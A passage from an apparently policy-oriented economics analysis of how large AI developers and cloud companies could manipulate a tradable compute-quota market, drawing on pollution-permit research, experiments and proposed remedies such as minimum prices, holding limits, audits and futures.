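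However, a reserve can give a large buyer a reason to push the price up. Suppose quotas expire each year, there is no minimum price, and the regulator adds four quotas to next year's auction whenever this year's price reaches 6. The large buyer usually gains 16.7 a year. If it buys six quotas this year, the price reaches 6 and its gain falls to 6. Next year there are 14 quotas, so it can buy 4.67 at a price of 0.67 and gain 32.7. Over the two years it is 5.3 better off, and the regulator has loosened the cap by four quotas in response to a shortage the buyer created.

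The trick would not be profitable with a reserve of two quotas. It would also fail if the regulator sold the reserve only at a price of 6 or more, because the extra quotas then could not lower next year's price.

RGGI, the carbon market in the north-eastern United States, follows that safer rule. Since 2014 it has kept a reserve of extra allowances, which it sells only when an auction would otherwise clear above a trigger price. In March 2014 bidders bought the year's entire reserve of 5 million allowances at the trigger price of $4. The next auction cleared at $5.02, so the reserve limited the price only until it ran out.

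RGGI's minimum price has mattered too. From late 2010 to the end of 2012, its auctions cleared at the minimum, which was below $2, and many allowances went unsold. A large buyer holding back demand could produce that pattern, but so could a cap that was too loose. The cap was well above actual emissions, and the states cut it by 45% for 2014. Regulators could see the excess because they had measurements of power plant emissions. A compute regulator could likewise measure use, but not how much compute firms would have bought if no buyer had understated its demand to lower the price.

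## Buying quotas to exclude rivals, and storing them

In the cases discussed so far, large buyers hold back their purchases to keep the price down. A large buyer can also gain by buying more quotas than it would otherwise want, because its competitors cannot use the quotas it holds. *Exclusionary manipulation of markets for pollution rights* (Misiolek and Elder, 1989) was the first paper to analyse this motive in a permit market.

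Suppose a developer sells 100 units of an AI service. Each quota it takes from its competitors forces them to sell less, which raises the market price of the service by 0.05. The developer then earns an extra 5 on its own sales. This extra 5 is the quota's exclusion value, which adds to whatever the developer earns by using the quota.

### Two motives that pull in opposite directions

In the running example, suppose excluding rivals is worth k per quota to the large buyer, so its marginal value rises from 10 − q to 10 + k − q. In an ordinary uniform-price auction, one more quota adds 2q to its bill, so it buys (10 + k)/3. In Montero's auction with rebates, one more quota costs it only q, so it buys (10 + k)/2. In both auctions, the clearing price equals the number of quotas it buys. The losses in the table count only the value of using the compute.

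| Exclusion value per quota (k) | Large buyer takes, ordinary auction | Value lost | Large buyer takes, truthful auction | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.33 | 2.78 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 7.5 | 6.25 |
| 8 | 6 | 1 | 9 | 16 |

In the ordinary auction, a moderate exclusion value improves the split. At k = 5, the large buyer's wish to exclude competitors exactly cancels its wish to keep the price low, and each side gets five quotas. At k = 8, the large buyer takes six quotas at a price of 6, which leaves the small buyers with too few.

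The truthful auction gives a better split than the ordinary one only if k is below 2. Its rebate removes the buyer's reason to understate its demand, but that understatement had limited the effect of the exclusion motive. The auction allocates quotas by the values firms bid, and those values include the gain from weakening a competitor. This is a serious weakness in a market where the main bidders compete for the same customers.

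Even the efficient split at k = 5 may leave customers worse off, because the buyer can still raise the price of its services. Godby's *The Effect of Market Power in Emission Permit Markets* (1997) points out that the total effect depends on whether the gain in the permit market outweighs the damage in the product market.

Free quotas do not solve the problem either. Hahn's remedy was to give the large buyer the five quotas it should end up with. If k is 5, the buyer would then buy another 1.67, for a loss of 2.78. If the regulator gave it all ten, it would sell only 1.67, and the loss would be 11.1. Carlén (2002) notes in *Exclusionary Manipulation of Carbon Permit Markets* that a government cannot remove the incentive to exclude through the initial allocation alone. The government could offset the incentive by giving the buyer 5 − k free quotas, but only if k is no more than 5 and the government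 knows k, which no firm would volunteer.

### When exclusion pays

Buying quotas to hurt competitors is expensive, and a large firm gains from it only if the price of its product rises by more than its average cost. Suppose the developer in the example above pays 3 more for an extra quota than the compute is worth to it. Spread over 100 units of service, this raises its average cost by 0.03, while the price of the service rises by 0.05. A firm with large sales can therefore profit even when it overpays for quotas.

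In Godby's account of Misiolek and Elder's conditions, exclusion is more profitable when the firm's purchases move the permit price a lot and when higher permit prices cause competitors to cut their output sharply. It is also more profitable when customers have few alternatives and competitors cannot easily expand when the product price rises.

Godby points out that a higher product price makes permits more valuable to competitors, who then bid more for them. In his example, a small firm has a production cost of 15 and must spend another 200 on cleanup if it has no permit. A permit is worth 110 to the firm when its product sells for 125, and 190 when the product sells for 205. Above 215 the firm can make a profit without a permit, so an attempt to exclude it may fail after the large firm has already paid for the extra permits.

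Unlike a polluter, which can clean up its production if it lacks permits, a developer without quotas can only make its software more efficient or move its computing outside the scheme, and neither is quick. Excluding rivals by buying quotas could therefore be more effective with compute than with pollution.

von der Fehr (1993), in *Tradable Emission Rights and Strategic Interaction*, considers a more extreme case, in which one of two equal firms buys all of the other's permits. To put numbers on his model, suppose customers buy one unit less for every increase of 1 in the price and buy nothing at 100. A firm with half of the permits has a cost of 10 per unit, and a firm with all of them has a cost of 5. When each firm holds half, each sells 30 units at a price of 40 and makes 900. A single firm with all the permits would sell 47.5 units at 52.5 and make about 2,256. It could pay its competitor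 anything between 900 and 1,356 to leave, and both would be better off. Their combined profit rises by 456, but customers lose 672.

This is much like a merger, except that high prices after a merger may attract new firms, whereas the owner of all the permits can keep them out. Competition authorities might forbid the purchase, but von der Fehr expects firms to aim for the most unequal split that the authorities allow. He also finds that firms would typically spend too little on equipment that reduces their need for permits, because needing more permits makes them tougher bidders. Bornstein and Bedi want a compute scheme to encourage efficient software, and this effect could weaken that incentive.

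The buyout is less attractive if the two firms' products are very different, if costs rise steeply with output, or if firms can operate profitably without permits. It is also harder when firms in other industries hold permits they would sell, which is an argument for a broad compute scheme. If only 30% of the quotas a developer buys come from its competitors and the rest come from search engines, advertising systems and other users, an exclusion value of 5 falls to 1.5. Under a cap on frontier developers alone, every quota would come from a competitor. However, if there are several large developers, a buyout that weakens one of them benefits all the others, so each would prefer that another developer pay for it.

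### Why purchases do not reveal the motive

A regulator cannot always detect exclusion by watching for firms that buy unusually many quotas. In Montero's example, one large firm and a group of small ones have identical costs, share two permits and sell the same product. He compares a large firm that takes the product price as given with one that uses its power over that price. The large firm can move the permit price in both cases.

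| Large firm's free permits | Its permit trade, without power over the product price | Its permit trade, with that power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | buys 0.33 | buys 0.33 |
| 1 | none | none |
| 1.5 | sells 0.33 | sells 0.33 |

In this example, the large firm's power in the product market does not change the permit trade, because three effects cancel exactly. The firm has a reason to keep permits away from competitors. But it also cuts its own output to raise the product price, so it needs fewer permits. And its permit sales depress the permit price less than before, because the small firms respond to cheaper permits by producing more. Customers are still worse off, because when each side starts with one permit, total output falls from 4 to 3.77 and the product price rises from 6 to 6.23.

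Montero admits that the exact cancellation is partly due to the numbers he chose. Other researchers, including Sartzetakis in 1997, have studied when firms profit from raising their competitors' costs in markets with several large firms. Montero doubts that a regulator can learn from such theories what to look for in trading records. A firm that buys many permits may be excluding competitors or may need the permits. Conversely, in the running example, a buyer with an exclusion value of 5 takes five quotas at a price of 5, exactly as an honest price-taker would, so normal purchases do not prove that a buyer has no exclusion motive. A regulator would also have to look at the firms' product market.

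### Laboratory markets with a product to sell

Godby tested the theory in an experiment with 132 participants, most of them undergraduates. *Strategic Manipulation of Pollution Permit Markets* (Brown-Kruse, Elliott and Godby, 1995) also reports the experiment. Each of the 12 sessions had one large firm, which could produce ten units, and ten small firms, which could produce one unit each. The firms traded ten permits in a double auction, then decided how much to produce. Unused permits expired after each of the ten periods. The large firm knew the small firms' costs.

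Godby varied the initial allocation of permits and how the product price was set. Either the large firm received all ten permits or each small firm received one. The product price was either fixed at its competitive level of 125 or varied with total output, in which case the large firm could gain by excluding competitors. Under competition, permits would have traded at about 105 and the large firm would have ended with six or seven.

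| Permits at the start | Product price | Average permit price | Permits the large firm ended with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small firms | fixed | 87 | 2.7 |
| Large firm | fixed | 125 | 7.2 |
| Small firms | varies with output | 64 | 1.9 |
| Large firm | varies with output | 207 | 7.8 |

When the large firm started with all the permits and could affect the product price, it sold few of them, and on average about two permits per period went unused. It made 97% of all profits. Total value fell below what it would have been without any permit trade, and the shortfall was 1.4 times the gain that perfect trade would have brought. (That gain was small, so the multiple makes the damage sound larger than it was.)

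Godby found no sign of exclusion when the large firm had to buy its permits. The theory predicted this, because each purchase would have raised the price of the rest. The firm instead bought very few permits and kept their price low. There was still a loss equal to 42% of the possible gain, perhaps because small firms held on to permits to be sure they could produce. The contrast is a reason to be wary of giving leading developers large free allocations in a compute scheme. A later article, *Market Power in Laboratory Emission Permit Markets* (Godby, 2002), again reports repeated manipulation by the large firm.

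Carlén objected that Godby's firms had to settle their permit holdings before they knew the product price. In real carbon markets, a company can emit first and hand over permits after the end of the year. He therefore ran three sessions with similar costs in which participants could trade permits while they sold electricity and for three minutes afterwards. The large firm again received all ten permits. He also described the setting to participants as a carbon market, paid them more and gave the small firms better information about one another's costs.

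In the last two periods, the large firm held an average of 6.3 permits, compared with the nine it would have held to exclude rivals. The closing permit price averaged 100, close to the competitive level and far below the 180 that exclusion would have produced. The large firm still held back electricity, but it did not seem to use permits to do so. Because the experiment had only three sessions and changed several things at once, it cannot show which change mattered, but it suggests that Godby's result depends on the trading rules.

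Letting developers buy quotas after they have used the compute might therefore protect small firms, which would no longer have to guess what a quota will be worth. But in eight of the 15 periods, some of Carlén's firms ended up short of permits and paid a fine, and in four, total emissions exceeded the cap. Such overruns could be acceptable in a scheme to save electricity. If the cap exists to prevent dangerous training runs, though, developers must hold enough quotas before they start a run.

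### Cloud companies and the developers they supply

Google, Amazon and Microsoft rent compute to developers whose models compete with their own. A cloud company that prevents such a developer from getting a quota may help its own AI business, but it loses rent from that developer, and any shares it owns in the developer become less valuable.

Suppose keeping one quota from a developer adds 3 to the profits of the cloud company's own AI business. The idle chip costs the cloud company 1.5 in rent. The quota would have added 4 to the developer's profits, and the cloud company owns 9% of the developer, so it also loses 0.36. The exclusion value is then 3 − 1.5 − 0.36 = 1.14. The cloud company might also lose fees from reselling the developer's models, which would reduce the exclusion value further.

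Long contracts like Anthropic's can weaken this restraint. If the developer is responsible for obtaining quotas, a cloud company that outbids it may still collect the full rent, because the minimum payments are due even on idle chips. This raises the exclusion value in the example to 2.64. In a truthful auction, the large buyer in the running example would take 6.3 quotas instead of 5.6. Regulators could reduce the incentive to exclude developers by suspending minimum payments when a developer cannot get quotas.

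If chip owners must hold the quotas instead, a cloud company would not even have to outbid a developer that is its customer. It could serve its own laboratory first and tell the developer that it had run short. This resembles the case in Godby's experiment where the large firm began with all the permits, and it is another reason to have developers hold the quotas.

Competition authorities have already examined these relationships, though not in connection with tradable quotas. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They warned that such deals could affect other companies' access to computing, make it harder for developers to change supplier, and give cloud companies sensitive technical and business information. In July 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority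 concluded that technical and commercial barriers made it hard for customers to change cloud supplier. A developer that cannot move quickly is easier to pressure, and a supplier that sees the developer's usage knows when a shortage would hurt most. These findings show that the means of exclusion exist, but not how large the exclusion value is.

### Saving quotas for later

Bornstein and Bedi would let companies bank unused quotas. If quotas expire each year, a large buyer with no free quotas and a large seller with all ten cause the same loss in the running example. Banking makes these two cases differ. In *Market Power in an Exhaustible Resource Market*, Liski and Montero (2008) study a scheme that issues many permits at first and fewer later, so firms save permits in the early years and gradually use them up. In their model, a large seller can still exploit its position, but a large buyer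 hardly can.

Montero illustrates this with two equal sides. Each would use two permits a year without a limit but receives only one new permit a year, and there are five extra permits at the start. With interest at 10%, nobody would hold a permit unless they expected its price to rise by 10% a year. The competitive price therefore starts at 0.449 and reaches its long-run level of 1 after eight years, when the extra permits run out.

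| | Starting price | Years until the extra permits run out | Efficiency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 0.449 | 8.0 | 0 |
| Large buyer, no extra permits at the start | 0.429 | 8.5 | 7% |
| Large seller, all extra permits at the start | 0.694 | 9.5 | 28% |

The buyer does so badly because it cannot credibly promise to trade only once. If it could, it would buy 1.44 of the extra permits instead of the efficient 2.5, which would keep the price down. But it would use up its permits after 5.8 years, while the small firms still had some left, and would then want to buy more. The small firms expect that later purchase to raise the price, so they hold on to their permits now, and the starting price falls by only about 4%.

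The seller does not have this problem. It can sell its permits gradually, which benefits it more than selling them all at once, and the starting price rises by 55%. Small firms that expect the seller to keep the price high have little reason to undercut it by selling early.

Banking therefore makes it easier for the regulator to allocate quotas. Hahn's remedy needs an exact allocation, but Liski and Montero find that with banking the regulator need only give a large firm no more quotas than it should use over the whole life of the scheme. A generous allocation in the first years does no harm if the firm will be short later. With banking, moving quotas from a large firm to small ones always makes market power less likely, whereas in Hahn's model it can turn a monopolist into a monopsonist. Liski and Montero see this as an argument for auctions, which make every large firm a buyer.

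The argument does not carry over directly to a developer that has to buy all its quotas every year. In Montero's example, each side receives the permits it needs once the extra ones have gone, so the price will then be 1 whatever the large buyer does, and anyone who saves a permit can count on that. Suppose instead that the regulator in the running example auctions 14 quotas this year and 6 next year, after which the scheme ends. Firms can save quotas, and the interest rate is zero. With honest bids, the price would be 5 in both years. But the large buyer can buy 3.33 quotas at a price of 3.33 in each year, just as it would without banking. Small firms gain nothing by saving more, because they expect the same low price next year.

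A minimum price for later auctions could make savers more confident about what quotas will sell for. If they are confident of a price of 5 next year, and interest is 10%, they will pay up to 4.55 for a quota this year, so the large buyer can no longer push the price down to 3.33.

### Fast algorithms and caps that change

Firms save quotas only if they expect the price to rise at least as fast as the interest they could earn elsewhere. The price can rise that fast because the cap tightens or, as Liski and Montero note, because demand grows quickly. Demand for AI has grown fast enough to make saving plausible, but better algorithms could raise or lower that demand.

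Suppose the large buyer has pushed this year's price down to 3.33. If each side's marginal value next year will be 12 − q, next year's price will be at least 5.33 even if the buyer limits its purchases again. A price of 5.33 next year is worth 4.85 today, so small firms will buy quotas to save, and this year's price will rise. If more efficient algorithms reduce marginal value to 8 − q, next year's price will be at most 3, so nobody will save quotas and banking will not restrain the buyer.

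A cap that may change has a similar effect. Suppose next year's price will be 5 if the cap stays the same, but there is a 30% chance that the government will double the cap to 20, which would reduce the price to zero. The expected price is then 3.5, worth only 3.18 to savers today, and the large buyer can again hold the price at 3.33. Under Plan A, the limit on production can grow fourfold every year, so permits could become cheaper over time even if the government kept to its plans. The protection against large buyers that Liski and Montero describe is therefore least reliable in the conditions a compute scheme is likely to face. Their warning about large sellers is harder to dismiss, because a developer with a large free allocation can decide each year whether to sell its quotas or keep them.

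Banking also makes exclusion easier to hide. When quotas expire, a firm that leaves some unused has to explain why it did not sell them, as Godby's large firms would have had to do. When it can save them, it can say it is preparing for a big training run, which may be true. Its competitors go without those quotas in the meantime, and in a fast-moving industry a shortage of a few months may put them behind.

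Saved quotas also weaken an annual limit. A developer that receives five quotas a year and saves two in each of the first two years can use nine in the third. This hardly matters for carbon dioxide, but it matters a great deal if the cap is meant to prevent very large training runs, so a scheme with that purpose should let quotas expire. Saving is less of a problem in a scheme meant to limit total electricity use over several years, provided the scheme does not give the largest firms more free quotas than they need.

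## Detecting and limiting manipulation once trading has begun

Some firms will still gain by moving the price whatever rules the regulator chooses, so someone has to monitor the trading. The most direct test compares the quota price with each large firm's marginal value for a quota. The two are equal in a competitive market. In the running example, a large buyer that limits its purchases to keep the price down pays 3.33 per quota, although one more would be worth 6.67 to it.

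Montero suggests estimating firms' marginal costs from public data on prices and emissions and comparing them with the price, though he knew of no study of the American sulphur market that had done this. But a firm's purchases at different prices show only the demand it chose to reveal. A large buyer that holds back demand will bid exactly like a price-taker with a marginal value of 10 − 2q. An engineer can work out what a power plant's filter costs without asking the owner, but nobody outside an AI developer can work out the value of a training run this way.

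In 1982 the economist Timothy Bresnahan showed how to solve part of this problem. A firm that exploits its influence over the price will change how much it buys when that influence changes, whereas a price-taker responds only to the price. Suppose another country joins the scheme, which doubles the number of small buyers and adds five quotas. A price-taker with a marginal value of 10 − 2q cuts its purchase from 3.33 quotas to 3 because the price rises from 3.33 to 4. A manipulator with a marginal value of 10 − q raises its purchase from 3.33 quotas to 3.75, even though the price rises to 4.38, because each quota it buys now raises the price by only half as much.

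The two firms look identical before the change but move in opposite directions after it. However, the test works only if the firm's own demand stays the same during it, and AI developers' demand can change a great deal within a few months. A firm that knew about the test could also imitate a price-taker until it was over.

### Indirect signs

A supervisor therefore has to rely on weaker signs, such as a buyer purchasing less quota than it appears to need. Suppose an hour on a chip is worth $4 to a developer that owes the rent whether or not it uses the chip. If the quota for that hour sells for $2 and the developer's chips stand idle, it may be holding back purchases. It may also be waiting for a power connection or keeping spare capacity for busy periods. A developer that plans to hold back can also avoid having idle chips by ordering fewer of them.

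A developer that runs its chips without quotas is cheating. In the trading records, its low purchases look the same as those of a developer whose chips are idle, so the supervisor also needs readings from the data centre.

Unused quotas are another sign of manipulation, usually by a seller. In *Further Results on Permit Markets with Market Power and Cheating*, Malik shows that a large firm may deliberately leave permits unused even when it cannot save them for later. In the running example, suppose the large firm receives all ten quotas but can use only four. Selling five at a price of 5 brings in 25, while selling six would lower the price to 4 and bring in only 24. The firm therefore sells five, uses four and lets one expire, although the small buyers would have paid for it.

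This happens only when the firm starts with more permits than it could use after adapting to the scheme. In Malik's example, a power plant has such a surplus because it receives permits based on its old emissions and then switches to low-sulphur coal. A developer with free quotas based on its 2025 computing could have a surplus too if better algorithms reduced its needs.

When identical quotas sell at very different prices on the same day, the market may be too thin for traders to find the best offer, or a large trader may be charging each customer as much as that customer will pay. The reported price may also be wrong. David Wender, a former trader quoted by the news site Transformer, describes how a cloud company could report a high price for chips while secretly discounting storage in the same contract. It could likewise report a high price for a quota sold to a developer while secretly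 discounting the computing time sold with it.

Trades between affiliates make it even easier to create false prices. Suppose nine quotas sell for 5 each and a cloud company sells one more to its own AI laboratory for 14. The group neither gains nor loses from the sale, but the average reported price rises from 5 to 5.9. If the regulator releases reserve quotas when the average reaches 6, a sale at 15 would trigger the release. A supervisor should exclude such trades from any official price, which requires up-to-date records of who owns whom.

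### The American sulphur market

Despite these difficulties, economists have looked for manipulation in three large permit markets. Manipulation seemed likely in the American sulphur market because four power companies received 43% of the permits for 1995 to 1999.

Ellerman and Montero (2007) compared total sulphur emissions from 1995 to 2003 with a simulation of perfect competition and found the two paths reasonably close. This comparison can help detect market power because companies could bank their permits, so a large seller that held back supply would have slowed the use of the early surplus. It would not work in a market where permits expire each year, because total emissions would equal the cap however the firms divided it.

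Liski and Montero instead followed the four companies' own emissions and permits. Despite their large early allocation, the companies were not net sellers over the life of the scheme, because they bought heavily from 2000 onwards. They also did not behave like buyers trying to hold down the price. In Liski and Montero's theory, such a buyer would never sell, but by the end of 2000 American Electric Power had sold about 1.1 million permits and Southern Company about 1.5 million.

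The two methods are quite different, which makes their agreement more convincing. But both depend on a theory of how a manipulator would behave, and neither measures the gap between price and marginal cost. Montero was also an author of both studies.

A broad compute scheme might be no more concentrated than the sulphur market. At the end of 2025, the four largest AI developers used about 34% of running compute, not counting the search and advertising systems of Google and Meta. If a scheme included only the five leading developers, the top four would have 89% of the compute it covered. The sulphur results are therefore somewhat reassuring about a broad scheme, but they offer almost no reassurance about a narrow one.

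### Nitrogen oxides in Southern California

The evidence is more troubling for Southern California's market in nitrogen-oxide permits. Holland and Moore (2008) tested whether its records fit a competitive model. Firms traded between the market's two overlapping permit cycles as the model predicted, but some plants held more permits than they should have needed. Holland and Moore do not explain why, and Montero speculates that market power contributed.

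Kolstad and Wolak (2008) conclude that generators selling electricity in California used the above-average permit prices they paid in 2000 and 2001 mainly to justify their electricity bids. Nearly 25% of the permits went to plants that sold electricity in the state, where generators had considerable market power during the crisis of 2000. The generators may have expected regulators to ask them later to justify their bids by their costs, and records of expensive permit purchases would have helped them do so.

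Overpaying for permits could be profitable. Suppose a company sells 1,000 units of electricity, 100 of them from a gas plant that needs one permit per unit. Paying 10 too much for each permit costs the company 1,000. If the gas plant sets the market price of electricity and the company can raise the plant's electricity bid by 10, it receives 10 more on every unit it sells, or 10,000 in total.

Montero doubts parts of this account. He asks how a generator could have justified always paying prices near the top of the range, since a regulator could see that others paid less. He also suggests an innocent explanation, that generators in a hurry to sell expensive electricity had a weak bargaining position when they bought permits. But he concedes that this does not fully fit Kolstad and Wolak's finding that generators' bids responded differently to permit prices than to fuel prices.

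The strategy requires only a thin market with widely varying prices and a regulator that checks costs. It does not require a large share like OpenAI's 28% in the narrow scheme, since the generators' 25% was divided among several companies. Montero considers the case very specific to California. AI developers mostly set their own prices, but the same motive could arise if a cloud company's contracts let it pass quota costs on to its customers. A supervisor could make overpaying harder by publishing a reliable daily average price that anyone could compare with a receipt.

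### The European carbon market

The economist Beat Hintermann found signs of manipulation in the European Union's carbon market, even though it covered more than 10,000 plants and so was much less concentrated than any likely compute scheme. In 2009, before this finding, Montero had listed it among the markets where market power had never been an issue.

His theory starts from the fact that a higher permit price also raises the price of electricity. Suppose the electricity price rises by r for each increase of 1 in the permit price. A company that sells y units of electricity, emits e tonnes and receives g free permits then gains

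r × y − (e − g).

The first term is the company's extra revenue, and the second is the extra cost of the permits it has to buy. If the company sells 100 units, emits 50 tonnes and r is 0.4, it gains from a higher permit price whenever it has more than ten free permits. With 20 free permits, it would gain from a higher price even though it would have to buy another 30.

In Hahn's model, this company would be a buyer that wants to push the permit price down, and Malik's model would not predict that it leaves permits unused. Neither model includes the product price. In Hintermann's model, a large firm that is given all the permits it needs still has a reason to buy more and keep them, so the allocation does not restore efficiency.

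Hintermann (2017) examined the ten largest electricity companies in the first phase of the EU carbon market, from 2005 to 2007, when governments gave away at least 95% of permits. Some companies held more permits than they needed, and he found that keeping spare permits in case their emissions rose did not explain the surplus. The holdings were consistent with an attempt to raise the price, though they do not prove intent. Hintermann concluded that market power is likely to be a problem in the early phase of a permit market.

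In a compute-quota market, whether a developer gains from a high quota price depends on how far quota costs raise the price of AI services. A developer with generous free quotas and large sales could profit from expensive quotas even if it also bought some, so a supervisor should not assume that every buyer wants a low price. The motive Hintermann describes would have been weaker in the sulphur market, because many American power companies still sold electricity at regulated prices, so the results there do not contradict his.

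### Purchase and holding limits

A regulator that cannot prove manipulation can still limit how much one company may buy or hold. A purchase limit applies to a single auction, while a holding limit applies to all the quotas in a company's account, including those it bought from other firms.

California's carbon market uses both. Under its rules as they stood in 2025, a company that needs permits for its own emissions could buy at most 25% of those on offer in an auction, and other traders could buy at most 4%. The holding limit, in millions of permits, was

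2.5 + 0.025 × (B − 25),

where B is the year's total. For a total of 300 million, the limit is about 9.4 million, or 3%. Large polluters need more than that, so California let them hold extra permits to cover their own emissions, provided they moved these into an account from which they could not sell them. RGGI, the north-eastern carbon market, also has a 25% limit for each auction, which affiliated bidders share. It has relied on that limit and an outside monitor instead of a general holding limit.

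These limits work best against cornering, in which a trader buys so many permits that others must pay whatever price it sets to meet the compliance deadline. A trader that can hold only 3% of the market is unlikely to manage this. The limits can also restrain exclusion. In the running example, a large buyer that gains 8 from each quota it keeps from its rivals takes nine quotas in a truthful auction. A limit of six would reduce the loss in value from 16 to 1.

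But a purchase limit does not restrain a buyer that lowers the price by buying too little. The large buyer takes only 3.33 quotas in an ordinary auction, so a limit of six has no effect on it. A tighter limit makes the outcome worse. If the regulator applied the 25% rule and allowed the buyer only 2.5 quotas, the price would fall to 2.5, the loss in value would rise from 2.78 to 6.25, and revenue would fall from 33.3 to 25. A scheme that auctions its quotas should therefore put a minimum price, which does restrain this buyer, before a purchase limit.

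California's percentages would not transfer easily to compute. In a broad scheme where developers hold the quotas, OpenAI would have about 11% of them, and a 25% purchase limit would never bind. In a scheme for five developers, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would have 28% and 26%, so the limit would prevent both from buying as much as they use. A 3% holding limit would be too low for all five developers under either scheme, so each would depend on the exemption for its own needs.

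That exemption raises the problem of private demand information again. California can base the exemption on measured emissions, which change fairly slowly. A developer whose compute grows fourfold in a year would need far more quotas than last year's readings justify, but the regulator could not tell whether the developer was forecasting honestly. The regulator could approve extra quotas against chips that the developer has already installed or firmly ordered, and lock them in an account as California does. This would prevent the developer from reselling the quotas at a higher price, but not from taking them to keep them away from rivals.

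The limits also have to cover groups of companies. California generally treats companies as one when the same owner controls more than half of each. By that standard, Amazon and Anthropic would have separate limits, but the supervisor would still need to see any contract that let a cloud company decide how its customer bids.

### What to publish

A supervisor needs a record of every trade, including the price, the parties and anything else included in the deal. It is harder to decide whether everyone else should see the same records.

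Publication helps small companies recognise a bad offer and lets outside researchers look for patterns that the supervisor missed. Publishing total use also shows whether the cap is tight. In April 2006, several European countries reported emissions well below their permit allocations, and the carbon price roughly halved within days. Until then, companies that knew their own emissions had an advantage over everyone else.

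However, detailed records can help large firms coordinate. An agreement to hold down demand is hard to keep if members can secretly buy more. If the regulator publishes each company's purchases, members can see who broke the agreement and punish that company in the next auction. With five equal developers and the same total demand as in the running example, the ordinary uniform-price auction clears at 3.33 and each developer pays 6.67 for two quotas. If all five agreed to ask for no more than two, each would get the same two quotas for free and would have good reason to keep the agreement.

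Evidence of this danger comes from Denmark, where the competition authority began publishing the prices that individual concrete companies had actually charged in 1993, hoping that customers would shop around. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997) found that prices instead rose by 15 to 20% within a year. They could not explain the increase by higher costs or a building boom, and concluded that publication had helped the companies avoid undercutting one another. Concrete is expensive to transport, so each local market had only a few sellers, much as a quota market for frontier developers would have only a few buyers.

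California publishes the auction price and the names of qualified bidders, but not how much each one bought. It also forbids bidders to reveal their bidding strategy or whether they plan to take part. A compute regulator could do the same, publish total use on a fixed date, and release individual trades only after a year or two. By then the records would be much less useful for enforcing a collusive agreement but still useful to researchers.

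### Large firms that hide their use

All of this assumes that firms hold a quota for every unit of compute they use. A firm that can hide some of its compute use needs fewer quotas. Hiding one unit saves a small buyer the price of one quota, but a large buyer gains more because its lower demand also reduces the price of all the other quotas it buys.

Chavez and Stranlund (2003), in *Enforcing Transferable Permit Systems in the Presence of Market Power*, calculate how often a regulator must audit each firm to keep it honest. For a large buyer the condition is

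chance of an audit × fine per hidden unit ≥ price + (rise in price per quota × net purchases).

The right-hand side is the marginal outlay from Hahn's model. Its second term is zero for a small firm. The table applies this to the running example with a total fine of 20 per unit of hidden use.

| Free quotas to the large firm | Price | Audit rate for the large firm | Audit rate for each small firm |
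|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.33 | 33% | 17% |
| 5 | 5 | 25% | 25% |
| 10 | 6.67 | 17% | 33% |

A large buyer needs twice as many audits as a small one, while a large seller needs half as many. The seller gains less from cheating because selling any quota it saved would push down the price it receives. The fine must also be high enough that firms don't choose to admit they are short of quotas and pay it. With no free quotas, a fine of 4 per missing quota would persuade the small firms to comply, but the large buyer would rather pay it than buy another quota.

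To choose the right audit rate, the regulator must know how much the large firm's purchases move the price, which depends on the small firms' hidden costs. Chavez and Stranlund point out that a regulator overseeing only small firms needs to know only the price. A compute regulator could avoid the calculation by metering the largest companies continuously, which would be affordable because there are so few of them.

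Enforcement costs also change Hahn's advice to give the large firm exactly the quotas it will use. Each extra free quota lets the regulator audit the large firm less, but it raises the quota price and so requires more audits of every small firm. When there are many small firms, the cheapest scheme gives the large firm fewer quotas than it will use, so it has to buy the rest. The adjustment is usually small. If the example's figures are in millions of dollars, there are 100 small firms, and each audit costs $50,000, the best allocation falls only from 5 free quotas to about 4.6.

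Van Egteren and Weber (1996) studied the case in which the regulator does not adjust its audits. According to Chavez and Stranlund's summary, giving the large firm a larger free allocation makes it cheat less and the other firms cheat more. Malik adds that a little cheating by small firms can be useful when the large firm is a seller, because small firms that can cheat buy fewer permits when the price rises, which weakens the seller's power. This would be a poor reason to tolerate hidden computing under a cap meant to prevent dangerous training runs, since one hidden run could do more harm than the seller's high prices.

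### Could compute futures supply an outside price?

The quota price would be easier to judge if the supervisor had another price to compare it with. Several exchanges want to offer futures on the rental price of AI chips. These contracts pay out if the rent rises above an agreed level, so a developer can protect itself against higher costs.

The exchange operator CME Group planned to launch futures on Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips on 5 October 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*), but the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) did not approve them in time. The CFTC had asked for public comments in August and received more than 100 (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*). The review of CME's contracts runs until 8 January 2027, according to the press release *Perpetuals Technology Powers First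 Compute Futures Market on an EU-Regulated Trading Venue*.

The same release announced that futures had begun trading in December on a European venue open only to professional members. The futures settle in cash against rental indexes for four Nvidia chips. Compute Desk (2026) calculates these indexes from private contracts for bulk capacity. Neither company has disclosed trading volumes, so it is too early to say whether the prices are informative.

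Even a busy futures market would not reveal a large buyer that holds back. According to Transformer, the index is built on prices from independent cloud companies and misses the private deals of the biggest AI companies. In the running example, it would therefore reflect what compute is worth to the small buyers, who buy quotas until another is worth exactly the price, 3.33. The large buyer's marginal value of 6.67 would not appear in the index, so the comparison would show no problem.

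Rents can also move in the opposite direction from the value of a quota. Suppose an hour of computing is worth $4 to the marginal user, who pays $2.50 for the chip and $1.50 for the quota. If the regulator tightens the cap, the hour might become worth $5 to the remaining users. But owners of idle chips would compete for those users, and the rent might fall to $1. The quota would then be worth $4, even though the rental index had fallen by more than half. Rents in countries outside the scheme would be a better guide to general demand, and could show whether a developer was buying less because of a wider decline.

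The index may need protection from manipulation. The CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) notes that most prices come from opaque private deals and that dominant companies may have enough pricing power to manipulate them. It asks whether a cloud company could move an index by changing its posted rates or by declining to trade while the index is being calculated. It also asks how to set limits on futures positions.

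Futures on the quotas themselves would be more informative and also change how large firms behave. Suppose the large buyer in the running example has agreed in advance to buy two quotas at a fixed price. It no longer gains from a lower price on those two, so they have the same effect as two free quotas. It takes four quotas in the auction instead of 3.33, and the loss in value falls from 2.78 to 1. A cash-settled futures contract has the same effect if it pays the buyer when the price rises.

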